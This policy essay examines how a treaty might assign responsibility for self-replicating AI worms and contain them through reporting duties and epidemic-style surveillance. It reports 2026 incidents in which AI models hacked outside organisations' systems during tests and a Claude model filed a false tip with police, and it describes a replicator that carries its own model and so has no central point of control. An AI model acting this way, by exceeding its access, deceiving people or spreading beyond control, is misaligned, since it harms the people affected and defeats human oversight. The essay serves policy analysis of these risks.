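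The police also had servers to seize. The researchers wrote of the June 2026 worm that "no single point of control can be taken offline to interrupt its spread". A copy that carries its own model needs no orders from a central server, so the police would have no connection through which to send a removal program. They would have to clean each machine or persuade its owner, manufacturer or internet provider to do so.

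### Late discoveries in 2026

Several incidents this year suggest that even the companies running AI agents may not promptly learn what those agents have done. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported that the company discovered the incidents after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, which illustrates why complete records are of little use until somebody searches them.

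People on the receiving end of such an incident may not recognise it either. In July a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was treated as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Nothing was spreading in this case, but if the number of copies doubled every three days, it would double 20 times in two months, turning one copy into about a million.

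Outsiders can sometimes find misconduct without a company's records. Fortune reported in September that Transluce, an outside non-profit research organisation, had found unauthorised activity by AI agents. That activity involved hacking, not replication, and the accounts of Anthropic's three intrusions and the police tip do not describe any copying either.

These cases are only indirect evidence about a replicator. A worm that breaks into thousands of machines should attract more attention than one false message on a website. But Claude's developers could search logs and stop the model. If someone downloads an open-weight model and it escapes, its developer can do neither, and the person who started it may not want to admit what happened.

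### Who would be in breach?

A Chinese company might publish a model, and someone in Brazil might then give it tools and tell it to spread, leaving copies running on television boxes in 60 countries. Investigators may identify the model quickly by comparing its weights with public files. That would lead them to the company that published it, which may have had no part in spreading it. Unless the treaty forbids publishing such models, the company would not have broken it.

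Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the acts of its officials and of people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. Brazil is therefore not automatically responsible for what a person in Brazil does. To prove that Brazil deliberately breached the ban, other governments would need evidence of such a link to the state. An internet address in Brazil would not be enough, because attackers commonly work through other people's machines.

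A duty to prevent releases requires less proof. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships. A replication treaty could similarly hold a state responsible if it knew copies were spreading from its territory and did nothing.

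The table compares three kinds of duty in four situations.

| Situation | In breach of a duty not to release | In breach of a duty to prevent | In breach of a duty to report and assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state's intelligence service releases a replicator | The state, if others can prove its role | The state | The state, if it hides what it knows |
| A criminal releases one | The criminal, under national law | The state, if it ignored clear warnings | Any state that refuses to help |
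| A company's agent escapes by accident | Probably nobody | The company, if careless; the state, if it required no precautions | The company or state, if it stays silent |
| Copies keep spreading years after anyone controlled them | Nobody new | States that leave known weaknesses in place | Any state that ignores requests to remove them |

In the cases in the last two rows, a treaty that only forbade release could leave no one to hold responsible for a serious outbreak. A duty to prevent outbreaks would largely solve this problem, but it needs a standard of reasonable effort. Rich countries could meet a high standard more easily than poor ones, and governments with full control over their internet would have fewer excuses for failing to meet it. Some governments would also welcome the duty as a reason to monitor their citizens.

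The duties to report and assist are the easiest to check. Suppose Canada sends Brazil a list of 1,000 IP addresses where copies appear to be running and asks for their removal. A month later, Canada can test whether those addresses still behave as if infected. The request and the reply are on file, and no inspector has to enter a building or decide what anyone intended. The test is imperfect because internet providers often reassign home IP addresses, but repeated requests would show which governments usually act.

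Checking whether a government reported promptly is harder, because others would have to know when it learned of the problem. But the same malware usually appears in several countries. If ten governments reported a worm in the same week and an eleventh, with many more infections, stayed silent for two months, the others would have good reason to question the delay.

Police already have channels for the necessary cooperation. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001, requires its members to keep a contact point available 24 hours a day for urgent requests, including requests to preserve data. Neither China nor Russia has joined. A replication treaty could set up similar contact points for all its members, even if they never agreed on inspections.

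### Treating it like a disease

Public health offers a different model from arms inspection. Health authorities watch for outbreaks, share samples and try to stop transmission, usually before they know where an outbreak began. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s International Health Regulations require governments to report a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask the country concerned to confirm or deny them. The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit has no comparable power.

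The same arrangement would work well for a worm. It would cover accidents, whereas an arms inspectorate might treat a report of an accident as an accusation. Governments would have a selfish reason to take part, because early warnings would protect their own networks. Computer emergency response teams, the national offices that coordinate responses to cyberattacks, already exchange such warnings across borders.

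Defenders also do not have to find every copy, because the population shrinks once each copy makes fewer than one successor on average. 华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic's researchers compared this to an epidemic. Epidemiologists call the average number of successors the reproduction number, R. If R is 2, protecting just over half of the vulnerable devices brings it below 1. If R is 5, defenders have to protect more than four-fifths (1 − 1/R). Once R is 0.8, a single release leads to about five copies in total on average (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5).

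Governments can lower R through ordinary security measures. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on household devices. Manufacturers can repair flaws automatically, and internet providers can cut off infected devices until their owners deal with them. Anthropic recommends making systems harder to infect, but ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company as also wanting people to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

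Cheap devices are the hardest to protect. The makers of off-brand television boxes seldom issue updates, and some may no longer exist. Even a good fix helps only where people install it. Microsoft published a fix for a serious Windows flaw in October 2008, a month before the Conficker worm began exploiting the flaw, but the worm still infected millions of computers, some of which were still infected years later. An AI worm could also change its methods when defenders blocked one route, so R might rise again after they seemed to have succeeded.

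Governments have sometimes reported disease outbreaks late, because a country that announces one may lose trade and tourists. The World Health Organization cannot send a team in without the country's consent. A government whose own agency had released a worm would have a stronger reason to keep quiet. It could join the warning network, contribute harmless reports, and learn from the other members which copies of the worm they had detected.

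Surveillance would also miss replicators that nobody has released. A military laboratory could develop one on a closed network for years without causing an infection anywhere. The UN Secretary-General's mechanism has a similar limit, since it can investigate a biological attack but not a hidden weapons programme. A copy that escaped but stayed on a single machine would also break the ban without causing an outbreak.
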